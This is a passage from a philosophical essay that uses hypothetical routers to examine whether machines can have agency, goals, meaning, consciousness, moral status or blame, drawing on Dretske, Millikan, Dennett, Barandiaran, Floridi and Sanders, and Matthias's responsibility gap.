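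Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, and admit that they have neither an exact definition of a frame nor a formal proof. Their examples show that one has to choose a frame, which is a weaker claim than that the choice is arbitrary. A car's speed depends on whether one measures it relative to the road or to another car, but each choice has a correct answer, and the road is usually more useful. Some frames may likewise be better than others for deciding whether a router pursues a goal. Describing the learning router as a fixed rule, for example, leaves out the feature that lets it find new routes when a line fails.

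Depending on a frame is also different from depending on what an observer can predict. The owner and the technician disagree about how predictable the faulty router is, because the technician knows about the heat. But the answer to whether it would restart less often if restarts stopped cooling it down should be the same for both of them, even if the owner doesn't know it.

### Looking inside the system

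Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency depends on a frame, it is a property of a perspective and can't be an objective feature of a system. They also think that behaviour is a poor guide, since very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They propose to look at how a system processes information internally, and distinguish three classes:

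- Class I systems have no memory. The output is the current input, perhaps made stronger or weaker, plus random error.
- Class II systems can have a memory, but transform their input by a rule that stays the same.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own earlier activity.

For Class III they write R(t) = T(t)[I(t)] + ε(t) and T(t+1) = G(T(t), R(t)), where I is the input, R is the output, T is the rule that connects them, G determines how that rule changes, and ε is random error. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, but that belonging to Class III isn't enough. One of their Class III examples is an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages, with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity, but they say it doesn't learn.

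The formulas for all three classes include noise as an error term, so extra packets can't move the noisy router into a higher class. The learning router seems to belong in Class III because the results of its deliveries change its table.

The scheme may not avoid choosing a frame. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers often use these names for the same kind of device. One could justify separating them if bang-bang thermostats had a memory and on/off thermostats did not. McCarthy's thermostat, for instance, leaves the heating as it is when the temperature is near the target, so its behaviour there depends on whether the heating was already on.

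The boundary between Class II and Class III has a similar problem. If the learning router's table counts as part of its rule, the rule changes and the router belongs to Class III. If the table counts as memory, the rule consists of the update formula and the instruction to use the lowest entry. Neither changes, so the router belongs to Class II. Kagan and colleagues describe a simpler component in the second way, placing it in Class II because the form of its equations stays fixed while its internal state varies. Someone who looks inside the router can see exactly how its past affects what it does, but must still decide which parts of the mechanism to call the rule.

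## Whether a machine's goals and meanings can be its own

The learning router seems to pursue a goal, since it finds another route when a line fails. One objection is that an engineer chose that goal, and would have written a different rule if customers had wanted something other than speed. Another is that the numbers in the router's table stand for delivery times only because engineers read them that way, just as the ink in a bus timetable is about buses only because passengers read it that way. If both objections hold, the router has no goals or meanings of its own, however well it works.

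### An out-of-date entry

Suppose the plain router's table has an entry that routes packets for Leeds to a neighbouring router, North. A digger then cuts the cable between North and Leeds. The entry doesn't change, so the router keeps sending packets to North, where they go no further. Most people would say the entry is now wrong. If it is wrong, and not just unhelpful, it must already have been about the network.

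The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that many philosophers think a system can represent something only if it can also misrepresent. For example, a belief that today is sunny must be false if today isn't sunny. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that only a system with "the capacity to get things wrong" has something like meaning when it gets them right, in a passage Egan quotes in *How to Think about Mental Content*.

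One could argue that the entry isn't wrong because it is an instruction, and an instruction such as "Send packets for Leeds to North" can be bad but not false. This is fairly convincing for the plain router, but less so for the learning router, whose entry for North is an estimate of how long packets take. If the entry is 10 units and packets now take 25, the estimate is 15 units too low.

One can also say that the entry indicates only whatever reliably produces it. Dretske called this natural meaning. When a working doorbell rings, the ringing indicates that someone is pressing the button. If a short circuit makes it ring, the ringing doesn't indicate a visitor, even if the householder thinks it does. Natural meaning therefore can't be false. The learning router's entry would indicate only that its past measurements produced an estimate of 10, which is still true after the digger has cut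 the cable.

We can explain away almost any mistake by changing what we take the signal to mean. A frog will snap at a lead pellet thrown past it. The signal from its eye is false if it means "fly" but true if it means "small dark thing moving". To count the frog or the router as mistaken, we need a standard for what the signal is supposed to indicate. Engineers supply one for the router, and the dispute is over whether anything other than engineers could supply one.

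### Original and derived intentionality

John Searle distinguished original intentionality, which a state has by itself, from derived intentionality, which it has because someone uses or interprets it that way. For Searle, a person's thought about Leeds has original intentionality, while the word "Leeds" on a road sign has derived intentionality. According to course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he argues that physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol, and that observers who treat a computer's physical states as symbols can give those states at most derived intentionality.

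On this view, an out-of-date entry in either the plain or the learning router is wrong only by the engineers' standard, even though the learning router revises its own numbers. Searle thought that brains have original intentionality because of their biological causal powers. He said much less about which powers these are, so it is hard to tell from his view whether an unfamiliar machine has them.

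On Dretske's account, an internal state of a physical system can acquire the function of indicating something if, through learning, it comes to control behaviour because it indicates that thing. In the blocking game that Räz discusses, for example, the model learns to step left at a left arrow because the arrow shows where the attacker will go. The internal state that the arrow triggers then has a function that no engineer specifically assigned to it. If the attacker later shows a left arrow but steps right, that state misrepresents the attacker's next move.

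The plain and noisy routers learn nothing, so their states can't acquire functions in this way. The learning router is a harder case. Deliveries change the number for North, but the engineer connected the numbers to the choice of line before the router sent its first packet, so experience sets the number's value without giving it its function. On a strict reading of Dretske, the learning router may not qualify, although the much simpler model in the blocking game does.

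*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) questions whether a state's history has to matter so much. It distinguishes a machine acquiring an internal state from that state becoming a representation. Engineers could preinstall a state that is "destined" to become a representation once the machine is working in its surroundings. The learning router's initial estimates might be states of this kind.

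Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske's account needs a point at which learning ends, because a state acquires its function during learning and can be mistaken only afterwards. But nothing marks that point. The learning router never stops learning, so one could treat its out-of-date entry as incomplete learning rather than an error. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't establish that misrepresentation is possible.

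Dretske also claimed that people respond to the meaning of symbols, while machines respond only to the symbols themselves. The router's circuits do seem to respond to voltages and not to anything about Leeds. Beckermann objects in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* that a symbol can't cause anything by virtue of its meaning, even in a person. If that is right, a neuron is no more sensitive to Leeds than a transistor is, and people and machines don't differ in this way.

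### Functions from selection

Ruth Millikan also relies on history, but not necessarily the history of an individual that learns. On her account, a thing's proper function depends on which effects of earlier things of its kind explain why more were produced, not on what the thing can do now. A malformed heart still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts kept their owners alive and reproducing by pumping it.

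According to Millikan, what a representation means depends on the conditions under which the mechanisms that use it have normally succeeded in doing so. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates the idea with monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive. If a monkey gives the leopard call when there is only an eagle, the call is false, because running into a tree is the wrong response.

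A router's announcement that it has lost a route works in a similar way. Its neighbours respond by sending packets elsewhere, which helps only if the route has gone. The out-of-date entry for Leeds is false by the same reasoning, since the forwarding mechanism succeeds by using such an entry only when the listed neighbour leads to the destination. This applies to both the plain router and the learning router, because neither the entry nor the mechanism has to come from learning.

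The noisy router's extra packets still have no meaning on this account. A designer might use them, for example to test the line, and they would then have a function, as a heart does. But the mechanism that sends them works equally well whatever else is happening at the time, so the packets cannot misrepresent anything.

Millikan's account gives the table a clear standard of error, but it may not make the table's meaning independent of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of such theories generally take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, by natural selection or another natural process. Engineers design routers deliberately, and manufacturers make more of the ones that customers buy. Even if this counts as selection, it works through what people want. Millikan also allows artefacts to inherit functions from their makers' intentions, which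 is close to the objector's initial point about the router.

### Whether human meaning is derived too

Dennett accepts that the meaning in a router's table is derived, but denies that this distinguishes it from the meaning of our thoughts. He begins with an American vending machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, and if a worthless metal disc puts it into the same state, we say that the machine has made a mistake. Suppose its owner ships it to Panama, where for some years the government issued quarter-balboa coins struck from the same stock as American quarters. Both coins put the machine into the same state. If a Panamanian company has chosen the machine to accept the local coins, that state now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and accepting an American quarter counts as a mistake.

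Nothing inside the vending machine has changed, so nothing inside it settled what the state meant. Most philosophers would accept this about a vending machine. Dennett holds that the same principles apply to people, and defends this with another story. A man wants to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401, and builds a robot to carry the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and sometimes cooperate with other robots without his help. It works out its own plans, including some that he would regret. If no artefact can have original intentionality, neither can this robot, however much it seems to think.

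But on Richard Dawkins's view of evolution, people are in much the same position as the robot, because their bodies evolved as vehicles that preserve genes. If the robot's purposes and meanings are derived because it exists to protect the sleeper, then ours are derived too, since we exist to protect our genes.

The comparison fails in one respect, as Dennett recognizes. The sleeper has thoughts, so the robot could get its meanings from him, but genes have no thoughts and natural selection represents nothing. An opponent can therefore conclude that selection produced creatures with original intentionality, which they didn't derive from anything. Dennett would answer that if meaning can arise from a process that has none, it shouldn't matter that the router's meaning arose from engineers whose thoughts have meaning.

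I think that is a fair answer to someone who excludes the router just because other things gave it its functions, but it doesn't show that the router has beliefs. Many people also won't want to accept Dennett's view that when two accounts of what a state is for are equally well supported, there is no further fact about what the state means. He applies this to human thoughts as well as to vending machines.

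### Three conditions for agency

A goal can govern an animal's behaviour even if the animal doesn't understand the goal. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, though it surely has no idea that this leaves it with all the food its foster parents bring. So the router's lack of understanding isn't enough to show that its goal belongs to someone else.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, propose a different test. They set three conditions that a system has to meet to be an agent:

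1. It defines its own boundary, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
2. It is an active source of its interaction with those surroundings.
3. It regulates this interaction according to norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

Their examples show how a system can meet some of the conditions and not others.

| Case | Own boundary | Active source | Own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
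| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that water enters by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium that swims towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A system can meet the second condition without supplying all the energy. A gliding bird, for example, lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements. The system also doesn't have to dominate the interaction throughout. Someone who dives off a cliff falls almost exactly as someone who slips does, but the diver's own muscles changed the conditions from standing on rock to falling through air. Barandiaran and colleagues call this modulation, and an agent can do it repeatedly, though not all the time.

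The learning router arguably meets the second condition, because it changes its table and so changes how traffic flows. The noisy router at best resembles the person with the tremor. It is the source of its extra packets, but no packet is a success or a failure for it.

All five routers fail the first condition. A factory made each router's casing, and people decide whether the power adapter counts as part of the router. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote that people give an artefact its identity, whereas a living thing owns its identity. Barandiaran and colleagues add that if every agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. If a bacterium draws its own boundary, that would also answer part of the claim that agency depends on a frame of reference.

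### Norms from self-maintenance

A living cell makes the membrane that encloses it, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that the cell needs to make more membrane. If these processes stop, the cell falls apart. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for it whether or not anyone is watching. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that there are things the cell ought to do to keep itself in existence. When a bacterium swims towards food, it regulates its behaviour by this standard.

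The learning router's standard is short delivery times, but its existence doesn't similarly depend on meeting that standard. It would run just as well if every packet arrived late. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only optimizes a function someone else has fixed isn't a model of agency. If owners throw slow routers away, fast delivery does help a router survive, but then the owner is maintaining the router, much as the mother cat warms the kitten.

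The faulty router comes closer to looking after itself. If it restarts whenever its processor gets too hot, the restarts may protect the processor from damage. An engineer could therefore see a safety mechanism where the owner sees a failure. But the router doesn't make or repair its processor.

A critic can question whether a system ought to do something just because it will fall apart otherwise. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and goes out if the supply stops, but few people would say that the flame has failed at something. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that a bacterium changes how it swims when food runs low, while the flame doesn't adjust how it gets its wax. This difference in behaviour is real, and it shows that the bacterium tends towards survival, but perhaps not that survival is a standard it should meet. The safer claim is that the bacterium's goal depends on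 its own organization in a way that the router's doesn't.

Self-maintenance also seems too narrow a source of human goals, since people smoke, go on hunger strike and climb dangerous mountains. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this. They think life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that habits or patterns of brain activity might also sustain themselves and have their own norms. A habit of taking an evening walk, for example, lasts only if the person keeps walking.

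The learning router's preference for North looks a little like a habit, because using North keeps its entry up to date. But an unused entry stays in memory unchanged, so nothing is at risk if the router stops using it. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran traces agency from self-maintaining protocells (simple precursors of living cells) to human autonomy. He holds that in agents, goals take the place of equilibria, the states in which ordinary physical systems come to rest.

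### Less demanding accounts

Elisabeth Pacherie points out in *Agency* (2026) that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. Tyler Burge tried to give one in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009). He credits very simple organisms with agency when the whole organism, not just a part of it, produces coordinated behaviour that serves its biological functions. For example, a paramecium is a single cell that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. For Burge, this swimming can count as agency even if nothing inside the paramecium represents anything.

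If Burge is right, a system can have either meaning or agency without the other. An entry in a routing table might be about Leeds even though the router isn't an agent, and a paramecium might be an agent even though none of its states is about anything. Unlike the three conditions, his account doesn't make agency depend on a theory of how a system produces itself. But it still relies on biological functions, so it gives no easy way to count a router as an agent.

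The lowest grade of agency is Samir Okasha's "minimal concept", which Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin (2024) quote in *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* as "simply that of doing something or behaving". The timed router plausibly meets it when it sends a status message, and the noisy router may too, unless one insists on the kind of control that its packets lack. Okasha's concept doesn't contradict the three conditions if one distinguishes the grades of agency, since a router can behave without having a goal of its own.

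### A router that looks after itself

Suppose an engineer puts the learning router on a hillside with a solar panel and a battery. The processor turns the panel to follow the sun and sends fewer messages when the battery is low. If the processor didn't do this, the panel would soon face the wrong way and the battery would run down, and the processor would stop because it runs on power from the panel.

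This router nearly meets Barandiaran and colleagues' formal definition of an agent. They describe an agent as a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, helps keep at least one other going, and would run down by itself. The router's charging and computing seem to fit, and the router also adjusts its interaction with its surroundings in ways that keep both going. In a note, they add that this regulation must come from the system as a whole, not a central controller, so regulation by the router's processor would not count. But they admit that this requirement is hard to spell out, and whether the router meets their definition largely depends on it.

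Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, discusses a much larger machine of this kind, Britain's electricity control centre, which keeps the supply on the national grid steady, partly by forecasting demand and calling on reserves. The centre itself runs on electricity, so if it failed to balance the grid, it would stop once its backup generators ran out. Nave nevertheless denies that it has a goal of its own, because its transistors and copper wires would survive the blackout and it could carry on as before when the power came back. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane break down unless the cell keeps replacing them, so a bacterium that has gone without energy for too long can't simply be switched on again.

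Nave therefore thinks that a network of processes isn't enough, and that the physical structures that make the processes possible must also depend on them to keep existing. The hillside router fails this stricter test. It would still fail if it had a mechanical arm that replaced its fan every few years, since most of its parts would last whether it ran or not. To pass, it would need circuits that decayed unless it continually rebuilt them from material it collected.

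Fragility seems a strange requirement for agency. Imagine two routers that find the same routes and follow the sun in the same way, but one has durable circuits and the other has circuits that dissolve unless it constantly renews them. On Nave's view, only the second could have its own existence as a goal. She could reply that only the second has anything to lose. That is a good reason to say its activity matters to its survival in a special way, but it is less clear why the first router should have no goal at all, since it would also stop working if it stopped following the sun.

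### Living things and pendulums

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle offers a way to describe self-maintenance without drawing this line. It relies on surprisal, which measures how improbable a state is:

surprisal = −log₂ p

where p is the probability of finding the system in that state. If a fish spends 99 per cent of its time in water and 1 per cent out of it, being in water has a surprisal of about 0.01 bits and being out of it has about 6.6. A fish that stays alive keeps returning to the less surprising state. Friston summed up the principle, in a line that Nave quotes, as "avoid surprises and you will last longer".

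This is almost the opposite of the router owner's idea that surprising behaviour is a mark of agency, although the probabilities here are those of the system's own states, not of what its owner can predict. Nave objects that the principle applies equally well to a pendulum. A pushed pendulum comes back to rest at the bottom of its swing, where it is most likely to be found. If having a goal is just returning to a probable state, the pendulum has one. Nave thinks Friston's supporters must therefore either treat goals as a convenient way of talking or attribute them to nearly everything.

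Supporters of the principle have tried to separate the two cases. In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues distinguished systems like pendulums, which respond only to what is happening to them now, from living things, which can also act on the expected results of their future actions. This excludes the pendulum, but the electricity control centre forecasts demand and prepares for it, so looking ahead doesn't seem to be unique to living things. One can accept that the control centre has goals, which is roughly what Dennett would do. Someone who wants to exclude it needs a further condition, such as Nave's requirement about physical structure.

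Nave also objects more generally that applying the principle means describing an organism by a fixed set of variables and rules, while organisms replace their material and develop new ways of behaving that nobody could have listed in advance. This objection counts more against treating the principle as a complete theory of life than against using it for a short period in which the relevant variables stay the same, such as a single swim of a bacterium.

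### Whether the origin of a goal matters

A router that rebuilt itself would still owe its design to an engineer, but that alone shouldn't disqualify it from having goals of its own. A woman may love the piano because her parents made her practise, and she gets hungry because of natural selection, but both the love and the hunger are hers.

In extreme cases, this is harder to reconcile with accounts that rely on history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact copy of a man. The copy would behave as the man did, but it would have no past, so on Millikan's account its states would have no functions and its thoughts would be about nothing. If lightning struck a scrapyard and produced a copy of the learning router, the copy would deliver every packet, but on the same account its table would be about nothing. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes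 that content depends on structures that remain present because of the kind of cause that gives them a function. The accidental router might eventually meet that condition if someone kept it because it delivered packets.

The three conditions avoid the problem for goals because they concern how a system is organized now. An accidental copy of a bacterium would therefore need food as much as the original did, while such a copy of the learning router would have no more stake in its deliveries than the original.

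One can check this without knowing where either system came from. If an engineer changed one line of the learning router's program so that it looked for the slowest routes, it would do so just as steadily. The change would not harm the router, and nothing in it would resist. A bacterium altered to swim away from food would starve. A router that had to buy its electricity with payments for fast deliveries would fall somewhere between the two. The same change would make it run out of money and shut down, but anyone could restart it by plugging it in.

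## Consciousness, moral status and blame

Even if the learning router is a minimal agent because it changes its routes to get packets delivered faster, that doesn't settle whether it minds when packets are late, whether unplugging it would wrong it, or whether it is to blame for a missed call. A paramecium acts, by Burge's standard, yet few people think that it feels anything or that boiling pond water wrongs it. People owe care to a newborn baby, who can almost certainly feel pain, but nobody blames the baby for crying all night.

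To conclude that an agent is conscious, we need a further premise, such as the claim that anything with a goal feels something when it succeeds or fails. To conclude that it deserves moral consideration, we need the premise that frustrating an agent's goals is bad for the agent itself, in a way that others ought to care about. An agent is answerable for what it does only if it also had some grasp of what it was doing and enough control to do otherwise. Someone might accept all of these premises, but none is part of the idea of pursuing a goal.

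Naidoo (2023) argues in *What does it mean to be an agent?* that starting with whether an AI system is conscious is an unhelpful way to decide whether it is an agent, because so much about consciousness remains unresolved.

### From agency to feeling

*The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* (Arico, Fiala and colleagues, 2011) proposes the AGENCY model of how people attribute consciousness. According to the model, simple features such as eyes, distinctive motion and interactive behaviour lead people to classify a thing as an agent, and this automatically inclines them to attribute conscious states to it. They typically don't have this inclination towards things they don't classify as agents. They can also override it, as someone does who sees a cartoon triangle as angry but knows that triangles have no feelings.

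*The Thought Experiments are Rigged* (Adleberg, 2013) describes an experiment by Arico and colleagues in which participants had two seconds to accept or reject each of 120 pairings of a thing with a property. They attributed pain, happiness or anger to insects in 70 per cent of trials, to plants in 10 per cent, and to vehicles and moving natural objects in 6 per cent each. Participants also took longer to deny that insects had such feelings than to deny that vehicles did. Arico and colleagues had predicted this delay, because suppressing an inclination takes time.

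The response times fit the model less well than the percentages do. *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020) reports that participants were slow to deny feelings to plants too, although plants have no eyes and seldom visibly move. People may simply hesitate over anything alive. Robots are another difficulty, because in a survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, people credited a robot with moderate agency but hardly any experience. Adleberg answers that the survey measured a more demanding kind of agency, which included planning and self-control, and that people override their first impression of a robot because they know that robots are mechanisms.

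The faulty router has no eyes, but it may show another of the model's cues, which Arico and colleagues call contingent behaviour. Adleberg takes this to mean behaviour that people can't explain or predict from obvious physical causes. On her reading, the restarts might incline the owner to feel that the router is annoyed, even if the owner would never seriously say so.

Björnsson and Shepherd tested whether unpredictability has this effect. Participants read about a humanoid machine that behaved almost exactly like a person. In one version, the scientists who built it could predict and so control what it did, and in another they couldn't. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the machine had a conscious mental life. The average was 3.72 for the unpredictable machine and 3.22 for the predictable one, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later study, the predictable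 machine scored slightly higher.

In that later study, however, participants rated the unpredictable machine higher for free will (3.90) than the predictable one (2.91). Unpredictability may make a machine seem freer without making it seem more conscious. This may help to explain the results of the experiments on unpredictable gadgets, which combined ratings of consciousness with ratings of free will and other mental qualities.

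Another pair of descriptions did change the ratings of consciousness. Participants rated the machine's consciousness at 4.17 if it could behave differently when given exactly the same inputs again, and at 2.54 if it would always behave the same way. Björnsson and Shepherd found differences in the same direction in two further studies, though the difference in the last study was much smaller. So people responded to indeterminism, which is a property of the machine itself, but hardly at all to whether its makers could predict its behaviour. These ratings describe only what people think. The noisy router is indeterministic if radioactive decay sets its timing, but nobody has a reason to think that the decay gives it feelings.

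### How knowing the mechanism changes the impression

Adleberg argues that people are unlikely to see a thing as an agent once they understand it as a mechanism. If the AGENCY model is right, they will then be unlikely to see it as conscious either. She uses this to criticise several famous thought experiments. Leibniz, for example, imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, so that a visitor could walk around inside it. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Adleberg's objection has two premises:

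1. Describing a system as a mechanism affects whether people have the intuition that it could be conscious.
2. Whether someone describes a system as a mechanism is irrelevant to whether it is conscious.

She concludes that such intuitions are not a reliable guide. As evidence for the first premise, she cites a study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in which people read about a person's decisions, described in terms of either brain processes or thoughts and desires. Those who read about brain processes were less willing to say that the person was free or morally responsible, and one of them explained that "it was the chemical reaction that did it".

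Adleberg also cites a brain-imaging study by Anthony Jack and colleagues. Some volunteers answered questions about people's mental states, and others about physics, such as where a flare fired from a moving snowmobile would land. Reasoning about mental states went with more activity in one brain network and less in another, and reasoning about physics roughly reversed the pattern. She compares the networks to a microphone and an infrared detector that share one power supply, where someone with the microphone on shouldn't conclude that there is no infrared light.

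This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't directly test the claim about consciousness. Nahmias and colleagues asked about freedom and responsibility, and Jack and colleagues had their volunteers think about different things rather than the same system described in two ways.

The second premise is true but easy to misapply. Describing a doll as a mechanism doesn't change whether it feels anything. But if the description reveals that a recording produces the doll's cries, we lose our reason to think it is in pain. The technician's discovery about the faulty router has the same effect. Still, being describable as a mechanism is not in itself evidence against consciousness, since a neuroscientist can describe a human brain that way too.

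An intuition is evidence that a machine is conscious only if people would be more likely to have it about a conscious machine than about an unconscious one. The owner would probably feel that the faulty router had moods whether or not it felt anything, because puzzling restarts are enough to give that impression. A technician who had traced the circuits would probably feel that it had none, also whether or not it felt anything. Both intuitions are therefore weak evidence about whether the router is conscious. There are better grounds for denying that routers are conscious, such as how little they have in common with the animals that most clearly feel pain.

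### Agents at a chosen level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, tried to discuss the morality of machines without first deciding whether they have minds. They hold that whether something is an agent depends on a level of abstraction, which is a choice of features to observe. A mechanic and an insurer might describe the same car quite differently, one by its engine and the other by its market value, and both could be right. At a given level, an agent has to meet three conditions:

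- It is interactive, so it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- It is autonomous, so it can change its state without a stimulus.
- It is adaptable, so it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Suppose an observer records every packet that enters and leaves the five routers for several months, as well as any restarts, but can't see inside them.

| Router | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
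|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | No | No |
| Timed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noisy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faulty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The noisy router changes state unprompted, but it keeps sending extra packets in the same way however long the observer watches. Unprompted and unpredictable activity therefore meets at most one of the three conditions. The faulty router can fail even that condition at another level. If the observer also records the room's temperature, a restart on a hot afternoon looks like a response to a stimulus.

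The learning router's classification in the table is open to question, because one can also describe the router as following a fixed rule. Floridi and Sanders discuss the same problem using the example of Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes. Each box stood for a position on the board and contained coloured beads for the possible moves. Michie chose each move by drawing a bead at random. After each game, he added beads for moves that had led to a win or a draw and removed beads for moves that had led to a loss. Someone who sees only a long series of games sees Menace's way of choosing moves improve, so at that level it is an agent. It isn't an agent to someone who can also see the beads and the instructions, because at that level it doesn't adapt.

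By the same reasoning, the learning router would be an agent to an owner who can't see its program, but not to an engineer who can. This is uncomfortably close to the view that a thing is an agent as long as nobody understands it. Floridi and Sanders argue that some levels of abstraction are better than others because they serve a given purpose better. That is a fair answer if the purpose is clear. An owner choosing a router has good reason to ignore the code, but someone investigating a serious accident does not.

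The conditions may also be too broad. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that the tentacles of an octopus meet all three. If so, meeting them doesn't show that something is an agent in the way a whole animal is, because it might be only part of an animal.

### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders call an agent a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents in a hospital, H and W, that both monitor patients and adjust their methods based on results. H kills a patient and W cures one. One is a human and the other is a machine, but an observer at the chosen level of abstraction can't tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

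Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome, and people may then correct, disconnect or delete it. It is responsible only if it also deserves praise or blame, which depends on matters such as its intentions. They compare machines to a search-and-rescue dog, which may save someone's life while thinking it is playing a game. Other writers use the words less strictly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the two notions sometimes overlap.

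If the learning router sends so much traffic down one line that a clinic's alarm message arrives late, the router is accountable for the delay in this sense, even if nobody thinks it meant harm.

One objection is that this draws attention away from the people who made the machine. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) compares what a user and a designer can see. It argues that a machine controlled by a table that nothing can modify is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. The plain router is an obvious example. The objection might also apply to the learning router, since nothing modifies its update rule.

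Floridi and Sanders could accept that the engineer is responsible and still hold the router accountable. But it is hard to see what calling the router accountable adds to saying that it caused the delay. People find and repair a leaking pipe without calling it a moral agent. The best case for calling a program accountable is probably when a harm arises from many programs and people together. It may then be useful to find out which program to correct before anyone knows who was at fault, although calling that program a cause of the harm would often be enough.

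### Agency as a ground for moral status

Being able to do harm is different from being something that others can harm. Most arguments that a being deserves moral consideration for its own sake appeal to consciousness, and especially to the capacity to suffer. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues consider a second route, through what they call robust agency. The argument is roughly this:

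1. Robust agency is enough for moral status, even without consciousness.
2. Certain kinds of computation, such as some forms of planning and reasoning, are enough for robust agency.
3. Some AI systems may soon perform computation of those kinds.

They conclude that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon deserve moral consideration, and that companies should prepare for it, but they don't claim to know that the premises are true.

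The first premise is the most disputed. Its supporters can say that a being with desires has something at stake, because its life can go the way it wants or fail to. Critics will answer that a frustrated desire is bad for a being only if it matters to that being, and that nothing matters to a being that feels nothing. Examining a machine can't settle this, because the two sides could agree completely about how it works and still disagree.

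Whichever side is right, the learning router falls well short of what Long, Sebo and colleagues mean by "robust" agency. At a minimum, they require a being to set and pursue goals using its own beliefs, desires and intentions. More demanding versions require it to reflect on these states and decide whether to endorse them, or to judge whether they are rational. The learning router has one goal, which an engineer gave it, and can't adopt another. It doesn't plan, because it looks up the lowest number each time a packet arrives, and it can't assess whether speed is worth pursuing.

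Dennett's view makes the lower end of this scale harder to locate. If a system has beliefs and desires whenever its behaviour can be predicted by attributing them to it, the learning router has a few minimal ones, and someone who also accepted the first premise might have to give it slight moral status. Most people would take that as a reason to require more for robust agency or to doubt the premise.

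### Who is to blame

Unpredictability matters more for blame, because it can excuse people. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets this condition. The operator can learn from the instructions what the machine will do, and so is responsible for the results of using it properly, while the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't work as described. The owner of the faulty router is to blame if it overheats because they put it in a closed cupboard against the instructions, but the manufacturer is probably to blame if it overheats on an open shelf.

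Matthias thinks that this fails for machines that change their own rules while running. One of his examples is a lift that learns an office building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually become as short as possible on average, but couldn't have predicted this particular wait. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly take responsibility for a growing class of machine actions, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution.

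Rehak (2025) provides a basis for a reply in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, although he is arguing against the idea that AI systems have agency. He argues that the answers of a system such as ChatGPT vary because its developers deliberately built in random elements, so the variation results from their decisions and not from any independence in the machine.

The reply works for the noisy router. Its rules never change, so it isn't the kind of machine for which Matthias claims a gap. The engineer can't predict when any particular extra packet will come, but knows how often they come. Suppose that these packets delay one alarm message in 10,000, and that customers send 50,000 alarms a year. The manufacturer should expect about five delays a year, and the chance of a year without any is less than 1 per cent. Being unable to predict which alarms would be late is therefore a poor excuse for the delays.

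Matthias objects to relying on statistics of this kind, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts perform well doesn't rule out an error by any particular lift. That is true, but people can be responsible for exposing others to a risk without knowing whom it will harm. Matthias partly accepts this, since he allows that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling lifts without properly warning of the dangers.

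The learning router is a harder case because its engineer decided that the table would change, but not what it would contain after a month in somebody else's network. The engineer may not even know how likely a bad result is, but could still have excluded alarm messages from the random trials or set a limit beyond which the router returned to a fixed route. If a delay happened because the engineer neglected such a precaution, the router's unpredictability does not excuse the engineer. It can also be reckless to release a machine whose later behaviour nobody can check.

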